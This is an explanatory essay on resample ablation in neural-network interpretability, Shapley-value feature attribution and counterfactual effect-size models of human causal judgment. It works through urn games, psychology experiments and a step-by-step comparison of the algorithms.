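# Resample ablation, Shapley values and counterfactual effect size as one family of causal measures

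## Three ways of scoring a cause by replacing its value

Resample ablation, the Shapley value and counterfactual effect size all measure how much one factor contributed to an outcome. All three involve replacing the factor's actual value with another, usually a random one, and seeing how the outcome changes. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use resample ablation. The Shapley value comes from game theory, and data scientists use it to divide a model's prediction among the inputs that produced it. Psychologists use counterfactual effect size to model how people decide which of several causes was the important one.

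The idea of testing a cause by removing it is old. John Stuart Mill's method of difference compares two cases that are alike except that one lacks some circumstance. Psychologists call the mental version, in which a person imagines that an event did not happen, a subtractive counterfactual. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) traced 26 methods of explaining machine-learning models back to this idea, and observed that computational researchers had often arrived at it without drawing on psychology. Removing a cause requires putting something in its place, because a network needs a number in every slot, and a person who imagines a driver not turning left has to imagine the driver doing something else.

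### An attention head and two sentences

A language model such as GPT-2 takes a piece of text and uses layers of small computing units to compute a score for every possible next word. A component is any part of the model whose output an experimenter can replace, such as a single neuron or an attention head, which carries information from earlier words to later ones. A component's activation is its output on a given input.

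*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To test whether a head matters, the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the head's activation. She then runs the model on the Colosseum sentence, replaces the head's activation with the saved one, and lets everything after it compute as usual. If the score for "Rome" falls and the score for "Paris" rises, the head was carrying information about the landmark. She can repeat the test for every head in the network.

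Which heads she can find depends on the other sentence. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt changes the language but keeps the landmark, so it identifies heads that track language and may not affect recall of the fact. The answer to both English prompts is a place, so a head that only detects that a place comes next would not show up with either.

A resample ablation draws the other input at random from a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda also use the term for a swap with a hand-picked prompt, but the comparison with psychology concerns the random draw. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) applies the procedure to attention heads, with replacements from a pool of saved activations. The procedure also works on image classifiers. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) replaced the output of a network block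 with the output it produces on a random picture from a bank of 256, which they describe as "a real activation of the block, but for the wrong image".

Setting the head to zero would be simpler, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not guaranteed to be a neutral state for a component. The average activation is a somewhat better replacement, but it is still one constant, and the network may never see that value in normal use. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* gives the fullest argument for random draws and builds a test of whole hypotheses out of such replacements. Researchers usually want to know whether a component carries information relevant to the task, rather than whether the network could do without it. An activation from a random other input has all the usual properties of that component's activations and lacks only the connection with the present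 input.

That argument establishes what kind of value to use, but not which dataset to draw it from. The pool of donor inputs determines how large a change a resample ablation makes, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that the size varies between pairs of inputs without the experimenter choosing it.

### A hiring recommendation

Feature attribution measures how much each input contributed to a single prediction. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends applicants to a moving company. The system scores an applicant 1 if he is male and a good lifter, and scores everyone else 0. A man who lifts well therefore scores 1. The average score among applicants is 0.5, so the difference to divide between his two features is 0.5.

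The system cannot run with a feature missing, so the analyst fills in another applicant's value. A feature's Shapley value is the average gain from restoring its actual value when the features are restored in random order. With fill-in values from the applicant population, lifting gets 0.45 and being male gets 0.05.

The system treats the two features exactly alike, but their scores differ because of the makeup of the population. Nine applicants in ten are men, so a replacement seldom changes that feature, while only half are good lifters. If the analyst instead makes both values of each feature equally likely, the average score drops to 0.25 and each feature gets 0.375. The scores change because the reference distribution, which supplies the replacement values, has changed, while the model and the applicant stay the same.

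### Lightning and oxygen

People also give more credit to the rarer of two necessary conditions. If lightning strikes a dead tree and the forest burns, the fire needed both the lightning and the oxygen in the air, yet almost anyone would say that the lightning caused it. Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, attribute this partly to frequency, since oxygen is always present and lightning rarely is.

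Quillien and Lucas (2023) stress in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* that even someone who knew every relevant fact about forest fires could not tell from those facts alone which condition was more of a cause. Psychologists call this further judgment causal selection, and normality is one of the main influences on it. In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) define normality as a combination of how much people expected an event and how closely it follows moral or conventional rules. Oxygen is normal in the first, statistical sense. The second, prescriptive sense covers cases such as a collision at an intersection, where both drivers had to be there for the crash to happen but people name the one who crossed on red. An event can be normal in one sense but not the other. On a road where most drivers speed, speeding is statistically normal but still breaks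 a rule.

The psychological theories explain such judgments by imagined replacement. A person thinks of other ways the situation could have gone, called counterfactuals, and the more normal ones come to mind more easily. Quillien and Lucas add that the person must vary the other causes as well as the candidate. Removing either the oxygen or the lightning alone prevents the fire, so the two look equally important. Oxygen looks like a weaker cause only when the person also imagines days without lightning, when oxygen was present and nothing burned.

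### Causal models and a shared notation

All three cases can be described with a causal model, which consists of variables and rules for how some variables depend on others. An exogenous variable takes its value at random, while an endogenous variable gets its value from other variables in the model. In the simplest model of the fire, lightning and oxygen are exogenous and the fire is endogenous. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and the variables that depend on it then take the values the rules give them.

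A neural network is a causal model too. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) treat each neuron as a variable, and the network's own arithmetic sets its value. In an interchange intervention, as they call it, an experimenter fixes some variables at the values they would have on a different input. The Colosseum experiment is an interchange intervention, and a resample ablation is one in which the donor input is chosen at random. Unlike the lightning, the attention head is endogenous, because the text determines its activation.

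The notation for mixing actual and replacement values comes from Merrick and Taly. Let x be the actual input, a list of the values that the variables really had. Let R be a reference, a second list of values for the same variables, which chance picks from the reference distribution. The coalition S, a term from game theory, is the set of variables that keep their actual values. The mixed input z(x,R,S) takes x on S and R elsewhere:

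z(x,R,S)ᵢ = xᵢ if i is in S, and Rᵢ if i is not in S.

The mixed input is x when S contains every variable and R when S is empty. The rule f turns values into an outcome, so f(z(x,R,S)) is the outcome after the replacement.

In the hiring example, x = (1,1) represents a man who lifts well. If the reference is (1,0), a man who doesn't, keeping only "male" gives the mixed input (1,0) and a score of 0. Keeping only "good lifter" gives (1,1) and a score of 1, because the reference is also a man, so replacing "male" changes nothing. Random replacement often puts back the original value, and does so more often when that value is more common.

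This notation needs some care with activations because heads in later layers read from heads in earlier ones. Replacing an earlier head can therefore change a later one that S is supposed to hold at its actual value. The formula describes the network exactly if the listed components do not feed into one another, as with the heads of a single layer, or if the experimenter freezes the components that are not replaced.

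### The urn game

All three procedures can be run on a simple game of chance devised by Morris and colleagues. They had 999 people rate how far they agreed that one of the draws caused the win, with the probability of each draw varying from 0.1 to 1. Quillien and Lucas use a version with fixed probabilities. One box holds a green ball and nine black ones, and the other holds four blue balls and six black ones. The player draws one ball at random from each box, so the chance of drawing green is 0.1 and the chance of drawing blue is 0.4. To win, the player needs both a green and a blue ball under the AND rule, and at least one of them under the OR rule.

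The two draws are independent, and multiplying their probabilities gives the chance of each combination:

| Green drawn | Blue drawn | Probability | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.04 | Win | Win |
| Yes | No | 0.06 | Loss | Win |
| No | Yes | 0.36 | Loss | Win |
| No | No | 0.54 | Loss | Loss |

Before the draw, the player has a 4% chance of winning under AND and a 46% chance under OR. In the actual round, the player draws both colored balls and wins, so the input is x = (1,1), with green listed first. The problem is to say how much each ball contributed to the win.

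If only the green ball is redrawn, S = {blue} and the mixed input is (R,1), where R now stands for just the new draw from the first box. Under AND, the win survives only if the new ball is also green, while under OR it survives any draw because the blue ball is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same contrast inside networks. Corrupting either of two components breaks the behavior if they work together like an AND gate, but corrupting only one has no effect if they work like an OR gate. Language models do contain backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the head that normally does the job.

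### Four choices

In the urn game, resampling from data is hard to distinguish from imagining how the round might have gone, because the contents of the boxes are the data and also determine what would be normal. Is resampling from data the same procedure as sampling counterfactuals by normality?

Two works on feature attribution partly connect replacing a feature's value with how people judge events. Merrick and Taly treat the reference inputs as the "normal" cases with which people contrast a surprising outcome. Covert and colleagues go further and compare averaging over replaced features with norm theory, Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's account of how people judge an event against recalled and imagined versions of it. In those versions, some features stay fixed and others vary. Covert and colleagues also cite the downhill rule, a finding by Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people mentally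 undo an event by changing something surprising about it into something more expected. Both comparisons are about how to remove an input feature. Neither covers activations inside a network or whether the resulting scores match people's judgments.

Covert and colleagues sort their 26 methods by three choices: how a method removes features, which behavior of the model it examines, and how it summarizes each feature's influence. Kousar and Zia complain that experimenters often leave similar choices unstated. Whether the procedures of all three literatures coincide depends on four:

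1. The source of the values. Replacements can come from a dataset, from a uniform distribution, or from a person's sense of what is normal. On the road where most drivers speed, a draw from traffic records will usually return another speeding driver, while someone with the speed limit in mind may imagine a slower one.
2. The variables replaced. Someone thinking about the fire varies exogenous variables such as the weather and works out what follows. An interpretability researcher usually overwrites an endogenous variable in the middle of the computation.
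3. The number replaced at once. An experimenter can replace one variable and hold the rest, replace nearly all of them, or let chance decide. Under the OR rule this determines whether the green ball appears to matter at all.
4. The score. The result may be a drop in the model's score for "Rome", a share of a prediction, or an average effect in standard deviation units. Even the same set of runs can yield either a plain difference or a standardized one.

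## How people are thought to sample counterfactuals

A psychological theory of this kind needs a rule for which counterfactuals come to mind and an account of how people turn them into a judgment. In the urn game, the rule must give the sampling propensity of drawing green, which is the probability that someone imagining another round will imagine a green ball being drawn. This probability can differ from the true chance of 0.1.

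Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, proposed that people's propensity to sample a counterfactual depends on how normal it is, both statistically and prescriptively. People can consider only a few of the ways a situation could have gone, and these may include what ought to have happened even if it seldom does. Someone who sees the police deny a suspect's rights may readily imagine them respecting those rights without thinking it likely. When researchers ask people for alternatives to an event, people tend to mention common ones and good ones.

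Causal judgments show the same mixture. In one experiment that Icard and Knobe describe, administrative assistants are allowed to take pens from a receptionist's desk but never do, while professors are not allowed to but always do. One day, an assistant and a professor each take a pen, and the receptionist runs out. Most people say that the professor caused the problem, although his action was statistically normal.

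The normality of one cause also affects the credit people give to another. In a board game, Alex wins if a coin lands heads and two dice add up to more than a set number. He flips heads and rolls a 12. People give the coin less credit if he needed more than 11 than if he needed more than 2. Psychologists call this supersession. The effect went away when the experimenters changed the rules so that either success was enough to win.

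### The necessity-sufficiency model

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe developed the proposal into the necessity-sufficiency model in 2017. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) describes the model as a procedure. To judge the green ball, a person imagines a draw from the first box, and the sampling propensity of green determines how often the imagined ball is green. If it is black, she checks whether the player would have lost, which tests necessity. If it is green, she imagines a draw from the other box and checks whether the player would have won, which tests sufficiency. Each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as 0, and the average over many checks is the causal strength of the green ball.

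With unlimited checks, the average settles at

K(C→E) = (1 − SP(C)) × Necessity + SP(C) × Sufficiency,

where C is the cause, E is the outcome and SP(C) is the sampling propensity of C happening. Icard and his coauthors left the exact definitions of necessity and sufficiency open. Quillien and Lucas use the ones they suggested. Necessity is 1 if removing C from the actual situation would have prevented E, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the probability that adding C would bring about E in an imagined situation where neither had happened.

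Suppose the sampling propensities equal the true chances, 0.1 for green and 0.4 for blue. Under the AND rule, both balls were necessary, and each is sufficient only if the other turns up. Green scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94, and blue scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.64. Under the OR rule, neither ball was necessary, because the player had the other, but each is always sufficient. Each ball's score therefore equals its sampling propensity, 0.1 for green and 0.4 for blue.

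People give the rarer ball more credit when the player needs both balls (abnormal inflation) and less when either is enough (abnormal deflation). Deflation also occurs with prescriptive norms. Quillien and Lucas describe an experiment in which a faulty computer deletes emails if anyone logs in, and two employees log in at the same moment. People give more credit for the deletion to the employee who had permission to log in.

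### The effect size model

Tadeg Quillien proposed the counterfactual effect size model in 2020. It has no separate checks for necessity and sufficiency. Instead, it treats the imagined situations like the data from an experiment and asks by how many standard deviations the outcome changes, on average, when the cause changes by one. Quillien and Lucas's *Supplementary Information* gives the algorithm in four steps:

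1. Simulate many situations by drawing every exogenous variable at random and working out the endogenous ones. Calculate the standard deviation σ of each variable across the simulations.
2. For each situation, create a "twin world" by intervening on the cause and setting it to a new random value. Work out what happens to the outcome.
3. Divide the change in the outcome by the change in the cause, and multiply the result by σ(C)/σ(E).
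4. Average the results over all the pairs.

In symbols, with n pairs and Δ for the change between the two worlds in a pair,

k(C→E) = (1/n) × Σ(ΔE/ΔC) × σ(C)/σ(E).

The second step replaces one value with a random one, much as a resample ablation does.

In the urn game under the AND rule, swapping a black ball for a green one changes the result only if the player also has a blue ball, which happens in 40% of simulated rounds. The average of ΔE/ΔC for green is therefore 0.4. This calculation leaves out pairs where the new ball has the same color as the old one, because both changes are zero and the ratio is undefined. The standard deviation is 0.30 for drawing green and 0.196 for winning, so green scores 0.4 × 0.30/0.196 = 0.61. For blue, the average is only 0.1 because green is rare, and the score is 0.25.

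These scores are also plain correlations. Quillien proved that the algorithm gives the correlation between cause and outcome across the simulated situations, provided that nothing influences both of them and the outcome does not influence the cause. If g and b are the sampling propensities of green and blue, the score for green in the two-box game is

√[b(1 − g)/(1 − gb)] under AND, and √[g(1 − b)/(g + b − gb)] under OR.

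Lowering g raises the AND score and lowers the OR score, so one measure produces both abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation. Raising b increases the credit for green under AND but decreases it under OR.

### What the urn ratings can and cannot decide

Morris and colleagues varied both probabilities in steps of 0.1, so participants' ratings show these curves in some detail. Under AND, people gave a draw more credit when it was unlikely and the other draw was likely. Under OR, they did the reverse. Quillien and Lucas point out that most theories of causal judgment cannot produce this pattern. Many imply that people always prefer the less expected cause, or that probabilities make no difference.

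In Quillien's original comparison, a version of the effect size model fitted the AND ratings better than any rival did, and fitted the OR ratings about as well as the necessity-sufficiency model did. Quillien and Lucas later tested both models on nine sets of existing data, including the urn ratings, and both fitted well. In some of the other studies people assigned blame within a team, and in one they judged how much each state that Joe Biden won had caused his victory in the 2020 presidential election.

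The nine data sets also left open whether people consider the actual outcome when they imagine alternatives. Quillien's original algorithm draws every variable from its prior probabilities, the chances it had before anything happened, so someone following it would imagine the same set of rounds whether the player had just won or lost. The algorithm still fit the existing ratings reasonably well.

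### Staying close to what happened

Imagining how this round might have gone seems different from imagining an average round. The likeliest result in the urn game is two black balls, but that is an odd first thought about a player who has just drawn green and blue. Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, had already written a rule that balances what was likely against what actually happened. They developed it for questions about what would have been true if something else had been different. In the notation of Quillien and Lucas, it reads

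SP(X=x) = s·δ(x) + (1−s)·Pr(x).

Here X is an exogenous variable and Pr(x) is the prior probability that it takes the value x. δ(x) is 1 if x is the value that X actually had and 0 otherwise. The stability s is the probability that the person copies the actual value; otherwise, she draws a new value from the prior. She makes this choice separately for each variable, so in an imagined round she can keep the green ball and redraw the blue one.

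At s = 1, every exogenous variable keeps its actual value, as in an influential earlier model by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. At s = 0, the person ignores the actual values and samples new ones. Lucas and Kemp illustrate the difference with a cook whose bacon has set off a smoke alarm. If someone had disabled the alarm, there would probably still have been bacon, but if the alarm had simply been silent, people may reason backward and infer that there was no bacon. Pearl's model does not allow this backward reasoning because it holds the background conditions fixed. With s = 0.5, the chance of bacon is 0.95 when someone disables the alarm and 0.487 when it is merely silent. The value of s that best fitted Lucas and Kemp's experiments was 0.53.

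They also derive the rule from a picture of branching worlds, in which two worlds share a history up to some moment and then develop separately. The longer the worlds have been apart, the more likely it is that a given variable has changed and no longer depends on its old value. A high s therefore corresponds to a recent split.

Quillien and Lucas used this rule for the random draws in the first step of the effect size model's algorithm. The model fit their new experiments best at s = 0.73. In the urn game, this value raises the sampling propensity from 0.1 to 0.757 for green and from 0.4 to 0.838 for blue, so about 63% of the imagined rounds repeat the actual draw of two colored balls.

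| Score in the urn game | AND, green | AND, blue | OR, green | OR, blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity-sufficiency, s = 0 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Effect size, s = 0 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| Effect size, s = 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

The order of the two balls is the same in every row, which helps explain why simple games with two causes could not distinguish between the models.

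### Four experiments with more than two causes

Quillien and Lucas therefore designed games with at least three causes. In the first three studies, participants played ten practice rounds and then watched someone else win. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how much they agreed that the player won because of a particular draw.

Study 1 had four urns, two with one colored ball in ten and two with nine in ten. The player needed three colored balls and drew four, so no single draw was necessary. For an unnecessary cause, the necessity-sufficiency formula reduces to SP(C) × Sufficiency, which here predicts higher ratings for the likely draws. The effect size model predicts the opposite. If the simulations follow the urns' true proportions, changing an unlikely draw changes the result in about 75% of rounds, compared with 16% for a likely draw. The 37 participants rated the unlikely draws 6.45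 on average and the likely ones 5.35. Although the sample was small, the difference was statistically clear and in the opposite direction from the necessity-sufficiency model's prediction.

Study 2a used three urns in which 5%, 50% and 95% of the balls were colored. The player drew one ball from each urn and needed two colored balls to win. In many imagined rounds, the 95% urn gives a colored ball and the 5% urn doesn't, so the result depends on the middle urn. The 191 people in the main analysis gave the middle urn the highest rating, 6.52, against 5.52 for the 5% urn and 5.12 for the 95% urn. The necessity-sufficiency model ranked the 95% urn first, though people rated it lowest.

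In Study 2b, the rules and urns stayed the same, but the player drew a black ball from the 95% urn, so he needed both of the other draws to succeed. If people imagine rounds close to the actual one, the draw from the 95% urn often fails in those rounds too, and the 5% urn becomes the main obstacle to winning. The 197 people in this analysis rated the 5% urn at 7.65 and the middle urn at 6.36, reversing the order from Study 2a.

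This reversal is the best evidence for the stability rule. The practice rounds were identical in the two studies, so participants could not have got the answer by remembering which urn usually went with winning. A model with s = 0 gives the same scores in both studies. With s = 0.73, the effect size scores in Study 2a are 0.46 for the middle urn, 0.33 for the 5% urn and 0.19 for the 95% urn. In Study 2b they are 0.66 for the 5% urn and 0.47 for the middle one. The correlation with people's five average ratings was .99 for the effect size model, .67 for the necessity-sufficiency model and .25 for the version with s = 0.

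Study 3 was less favorable to the effect size model. The player needed an orange ball and a purple one. Only one urn had orange balls, which made up 95% of its contents. Purple balls made up 90% of the second urn and 5% of the third. When all three draws succeeded, 291 people rated the orange draw 7.44, the likely purple draw 6.17 and the unlikely purple draw 4.11. When the likely purple draw failed, another 254 people rated the unlikely purple draw 7.57 and the orange draw 6.95.

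Both models predict the correct order within each condition. Across all five averages, the necessity-sufficiency model correlated at .98 with people's ratings, but the effect size model correlated at only .80. The orange draw accounts for much of this gap. Its effect size score falls from 0.81 to 0.23 between the two conditions, while people's ratings of it barely changed. Its necessity-sufficiency score falls only from 0.93 to 0.82, using that model's best-fitting stability of 0.15. But the two models did almost equally well on the individual ratings.

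Study 4 replaced the urns with videos of a pinball-like game. A flipper at the top sends a ball left or right, and a second flipper on that side sends it into a blue bucket or off the screen. The player won in each test video, and 357 people rated how much the top flipper's direction had caused the win. Their answers depended heavily on the flipper that the ball never reached. The average rating was 7.11 when that flipper pointed away from a bucket, so that the player would have lost on that side, and 4.95 when it pointed toward one.

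Even the unreached flipper's usual direction made a small difference. People rated the top flipper at 6.10 when the unreached one usually pointed away from a bucket, and at 5.91 when it usually pointed toward one. The effect size model predicts this difference, but the necessity-sufficiency model does not. Abnormal inflation appeared only when the unreached flipper pointed away from a bucket. In that case, people rated the top flipper at 7.24 when its direction was unlikely and 6.98 when it was likely. When the unreached flipper pointed toward a bucket, the corresponding ratings were 4.96 and 4.94. Correlations with the average ratings were .91 for the effect size model, .81 for the necessity-sufficiency model and .08 for the version with s = 0.

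Quillien and Lucas chose s = 0.73 to fit Studies 2 to 4 as a group, so these correlations make the model look somewhat better than it is. The reversals are stronger evidence, because Quillien and Lucas registered those predictions in advance. Two other rules that combine likelihood with closeness failed to reproduce the results. One of them copies either the whole actual situation or none of it.

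### Two people who break a rule

Gill and colleagues tested another prediction on which the models differ. Under the necessity-sufficiency model, breaking a rule should raise a person's causal score more when someone else breaks one too. If an outcome needs two causes, C and A, the score for C is 1 − SP(C) + SP(C)·SP(A), where SP is sampling propensity. Suppose an action has a sampling propensity of 0.8 when it is allowed and 0.2 when it is forbidden. Forbidding C then raises its score by 0.12 if A is allowed and by 0.48 if A is forbidden.

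In the first experiment, 1,000 people read stories like this one: a library has two copies of a new book, and Brook and Sam each leave with a copy, either by borrowing it or by slipping it into a bag because of unpaid fines. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether Sam caused the library to run out. Taking the book improperly raised Sam's rating by 2.75 points if Brook had also done so and by 2.30 points if Brook had borrowed properly. A second experiment, with 3,000 people, used wires and organs that did or did not work as they should, and the corresponding increases were 1.55 and 0.98 points.

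Gill and colleagues note that Quillien's original model seldom predicts this pattern. With the same propensities of 0.8 and 0.2, its score for C rises by 0.21 when A is allowed and by 0.19 when A is forbidden, a small difference in the wrong direction. But that version has no stability rule. With the rule added, 0.8 and 0.2 as the prior probabilities, and s set to 0.73, the increases become 0.19 and 0.26, which matches the direction found in the experiments. The finding therefore counts against the 2020 model more than against the combined one.

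Gill and colleagues looked for the same interaction in the urn ratings from Morris and colleagues and did not find it. They suggest that it may occur only with prescriptive norms, or that people reason differently when they see numbers instead of a story. Neither model explains why the interaction would appear in one setting but not the other, so the urn ratings are a problem for both.

### Preventing a prevention

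Mike knocks over a bottle in a bar. Jack reaches out to catch it, but Peter bumps into Jack and the bottle spills. The bottle would not have spilled if either Mike or Peter had not made his mistake, yet people usually name Mike as the cause. Philosophers call this kind of case double prevention, and some have taken the choice of Mike as evidence that people think of causes as things that transfer force to their effects, since Peter never touches the bottle.

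In *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2025) derived a new prediction from both counterfactual models. Peter makes a difference only if Jack would have caught the bottle. The more normal a catch seems, the more often people should imagine one, and the more strongly they should see Peter as a cause.

In the first experiment, 626 participants gave ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Peter now pushed Jack on purpose. When Jack was slow and the bottle was hard to reach, participants rated Mike 0.80 and Peter 0.53. When Jack was a skilled juggler and the bottle was easy to reach, the ratings were closer, at 0.69 for Mike and 0.60 for Peter.

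A second experiment, with about 2,000 people, used five new stories. In one, an office worker drinks a coffee after a morning of paperwork, but the barista has secretly made it decaffeinated and he gets tired. When the preventer (here, the coffee) was normal, as when he drank coffee every day, people tended to rate the person who blocked it higher than the original cause (here, the paperwork), with averages of 0.82 and 0.67. When the preventer was abnormal, the two ratings were about equal. The size of the effect varied a lot between stories, and the evidence for it was strong in only three of the five.

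Jack's catch never happened, so it could not have transferred any force. Theories based on physical contact therefore have trouble explaining why it influenced the ratings, or why the unreached flipper did in Study 4. The experiments provide less evidence about which counterfactual model is better, because O'Neill and colleagues had to estimate the sampling propensities from the ratings themselves. In the first experiment, each model had four adjustable values to match four averages. In the second, again with many adjustable values, the effect size model's predictions correlated at .96 with the average ratings and the necessity-sufficiency model's at .84.

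### Whether people draw samples

Sampling may be only a convenient way to describe the calculation. Quillien and Lucas do not claim that people draw samples when they judge causes. They compare their approach to predicting someone's answer to a probability question by assuming she runs a simulation, although she may have used a formula. Their model describes the judgments people reach but does not specify the mental steps that produce them.

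Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, propose a step-by-step process. In their Exogenous Sampler, a person starts with the background conditions inferred from the actual situation and changes them a little at a time. After enough changes, the result would no longer depend on the starting point and would reflect only what is likely in general. But people have limited time and attention, so they stop early, and their counterfactuals still resemble the actual situation. Stopping early would then explain the resemblance without a separate tendency to copy what happened.

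Rehder and colleagues tested this idea on 47 students at New York University, who learned how four hormones in mice cause one another. Hormone A usually produces B, and either B or C can produce D. Each student made 56 judgments, some about mice in general and some about five particular mice. For those five, the students judged how likely a hormone would have been if another had been different, and to what extent one hormone was the reason for D's presence or absence.

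The short-chain model and Lucas and Kemp's rule fitted almost equally well, with average correlations of .675 and .676 with each student's answers, so the experiment cannot show which account of closeness is right. A model that ignored the actual mouse reached only .566. Both leading models used the effect size calculation for judgments about causes, so the experiment did not test that calculation. Rehder and colleagues point out that the short-chain model also makes predictions about response times and the effect of time pressure, which could eventually help decide between the two accounts.

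The students differed widely in how much weight they gave to the actual mouse. The median stability, s, was 0.264, far below the 0.73 from the urn and pinball games, and about a fifth of the students were best described by the model that ignored the actual mouse. These differences suggest that s is not a fixed feature of human thought.

No model captured all the judgments. When all four hormones were present, the students gave A more credit for D than either leading model predicted. For some mice without hormone B, the students seem to have assumed that B would stay absent whatever else changed, while in the models it could return. Both models still matched the average judgments closely, with correlations of about .95. For individual students, the correlations fell to .73 on questions about causes and .64 on questions about what would have happened.

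### The second rock

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, and Billy's flies through the empty space a moment later. People say that Suzy's rock broke the bottle and Billy's did not. Philosophers call Billy's throw a pre-empted cause.

The counterfactual models give Billy credit. In the simplest causal model, the bottle breaks if either rock is on target, which is the OR rule from the urn game. If each child hits half the time, the effect size score at s = 0 is 0.58 for both throws, because in some imagined worlds Suzy misses and whether the bottle breaks depends on Billy. The necessity-sufficiency formula gives both throws 0.5. Copying actual values more often does not distinguish the two throws, since both were on target.

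Quillien and Lucas reply that their model covers only how important a cause was, which they separate from whether something was a cause at all. Billy's throw had no influence on the bottle, so it probably never becomes a candidate for ranking, just as the color of the trees is not a candidate when people ask what started a forest fire. They use this division to organize the problem and do not claim that the mind works through the two questions in order.

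The reply protects the model, but the model then needs a separate theory of which events were causes at all. Without one, we can't infer from a positive score that people would call something a cause.

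## Resample ablation and the effect size model compared step by step

The effect size model and resample ablation both use pairs of runs. The first run is ordinary, and the second repeats it with one value overwritten.

### Resample ablation as an algorithm

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define resample ablation by its replacement value, which is the component's activation on a second input drawn independently from the same distribution as the first. Written out in full, the procedure has five steps:

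1. Draw an input x from the dataset, run the network on it, and save the output.
2. Draw a second input x′ without regard to the first. Run the network on x′ and save the component's activation, A(x′).
3. Run the network on x again, but overwrite the component with A(x′) and recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Record how far the output has moved from the one saved in step 1.
5. Repeat many times and average.

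In a language model, a component has a separate activation for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, so the experimenter has to decide which position in x′ supplies the value for each position in x. Li and Janson match the positions in order, and if x′ is longer than x, they use only the opening tokens of x′. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead pools the activations from every position in 96 prompts and draws from the pool, so a value from the end of one prompt can replace one at the start of another.

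The number of donor prompts also matters. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts, using 15 donor prompts for each. On average, the replacement reduced the ablated layer's own contribution to the answer to about zero, but the result varied so much between donors that they recommend a reasonably large sample.

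### Matching the steps

McGrath and colleagues also treat the network as a causal model, with the input as its exogenous variable. On that reading, the two algorithms line up as follows:

| Effect size algorithm | Resample ablation |
|---|---|
| Draw the exogenous variables | Draw an input x |
| Work out the endogenous variables | Run the network on x |
| Draw a new value for the cause | Take A(x′) from a run on a second input |
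| Set the cause to that value in a twin world and work out what follows | Overwrite the component and recompute what lies downstream |
| Divide the change in the outcome by the change in the cause, then standardize | Record the change in the output |
| Average over the pairs | Average over the pairs |

Only the fifth row differs. Under the right conditions, the two procedures produce the same pairs of runs with the same probabilities.

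One condition is that the dataset serves as the prior probabilities, so that inputs appear in the first step as often as the person or experimenter expects. Another is that the "new random value" in the twin world comes from the cause's overall distribution, whatever the rest of that world looks like, as in *Causal Judgment in the Wild* (Quillien and Barlev, 2022). An activation from an independently drawn input meets this condition automatically, because A(x′) has the same distribution as A(x) and is independent of x.

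Some procedures called resample ablation do not meet this condition. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses the term for replacing an activation with the one from a counterfactual prompt paired with the original. Li and Janson count this as only a partial ablation, since the replacement still depends on x and may contain useful information about it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several rules for resampling features, which are patterns that a second network picks out of a model's activations. One rule redraws every value, while another redraws only the positive values and leaves zeros unchanged, so the replacement depends on whether the feature was already active. Only the first rule matches the twin-world step, and in GPT-2 the two rules ranked different features in the top 50.

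Resample ablation matches the effect size model only if the experimenter also recomputes everything downstream, because in a twin world every variable that depends on the cause can change. Holding the later components at their original activations would measure only the ablated component's direct effect, which can be very different. When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. The effect size algorithm would include that recovery.

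The scores differ even when the pairs are the same. An attention head's activation is a long list of numbers, so there is no obvious way to divide by the change in the cause. Interpretability researchers usually report the change in the output without dividing it. McGrath and colleagues use the score of the token that the intact model ranked highest, while Li and Janson measure how far the ablated model's predictions differ from the intact model's.

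### One prompt or the whole dataset

To learn whether a head matters in general, an experimenter draws a new x each time. This corresponds to the effect size model with s = 0, where the actual situation has no influence.

Often the question is about a single prompt, such as why the model completed "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then keeps x fixed and draws only the donors. This resamples the tested component and leaves the rest of the situation as it was, as if s were 1 for the background and 0 for the component. Setting s to 1 for both would be useless, because the component would keep its actual value and the twin run would never differ from the original.

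A result from one prompt may not carry over to others. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a component's measured effect includes its interactions with the rest of the network. They compared two swaps for each pair of prompts. The usual swap puts the second prompt's activation into a run on the first, and the reverse swap puts the first prompt's activation into a run on the second. If the component did not interact with anything else, both swaps would give the same effect.

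When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two swaps ranked attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On a task about tracking names, where the prompts differed more, the correlation fell to 0.15 in a medium-sized version of GPT-2. Randomly drawn donors usually differ from the original by more than one word, so interactions are probably large in resample ablations too.

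Averaging over the dataset treats the two directions equally, because any two inputs can come up in either order. If the activation is a single number, the effect size algorithm's average therefore lies midway between the results of the two swaps. An ablation on one fixed prompt includes only the first kind of swap.

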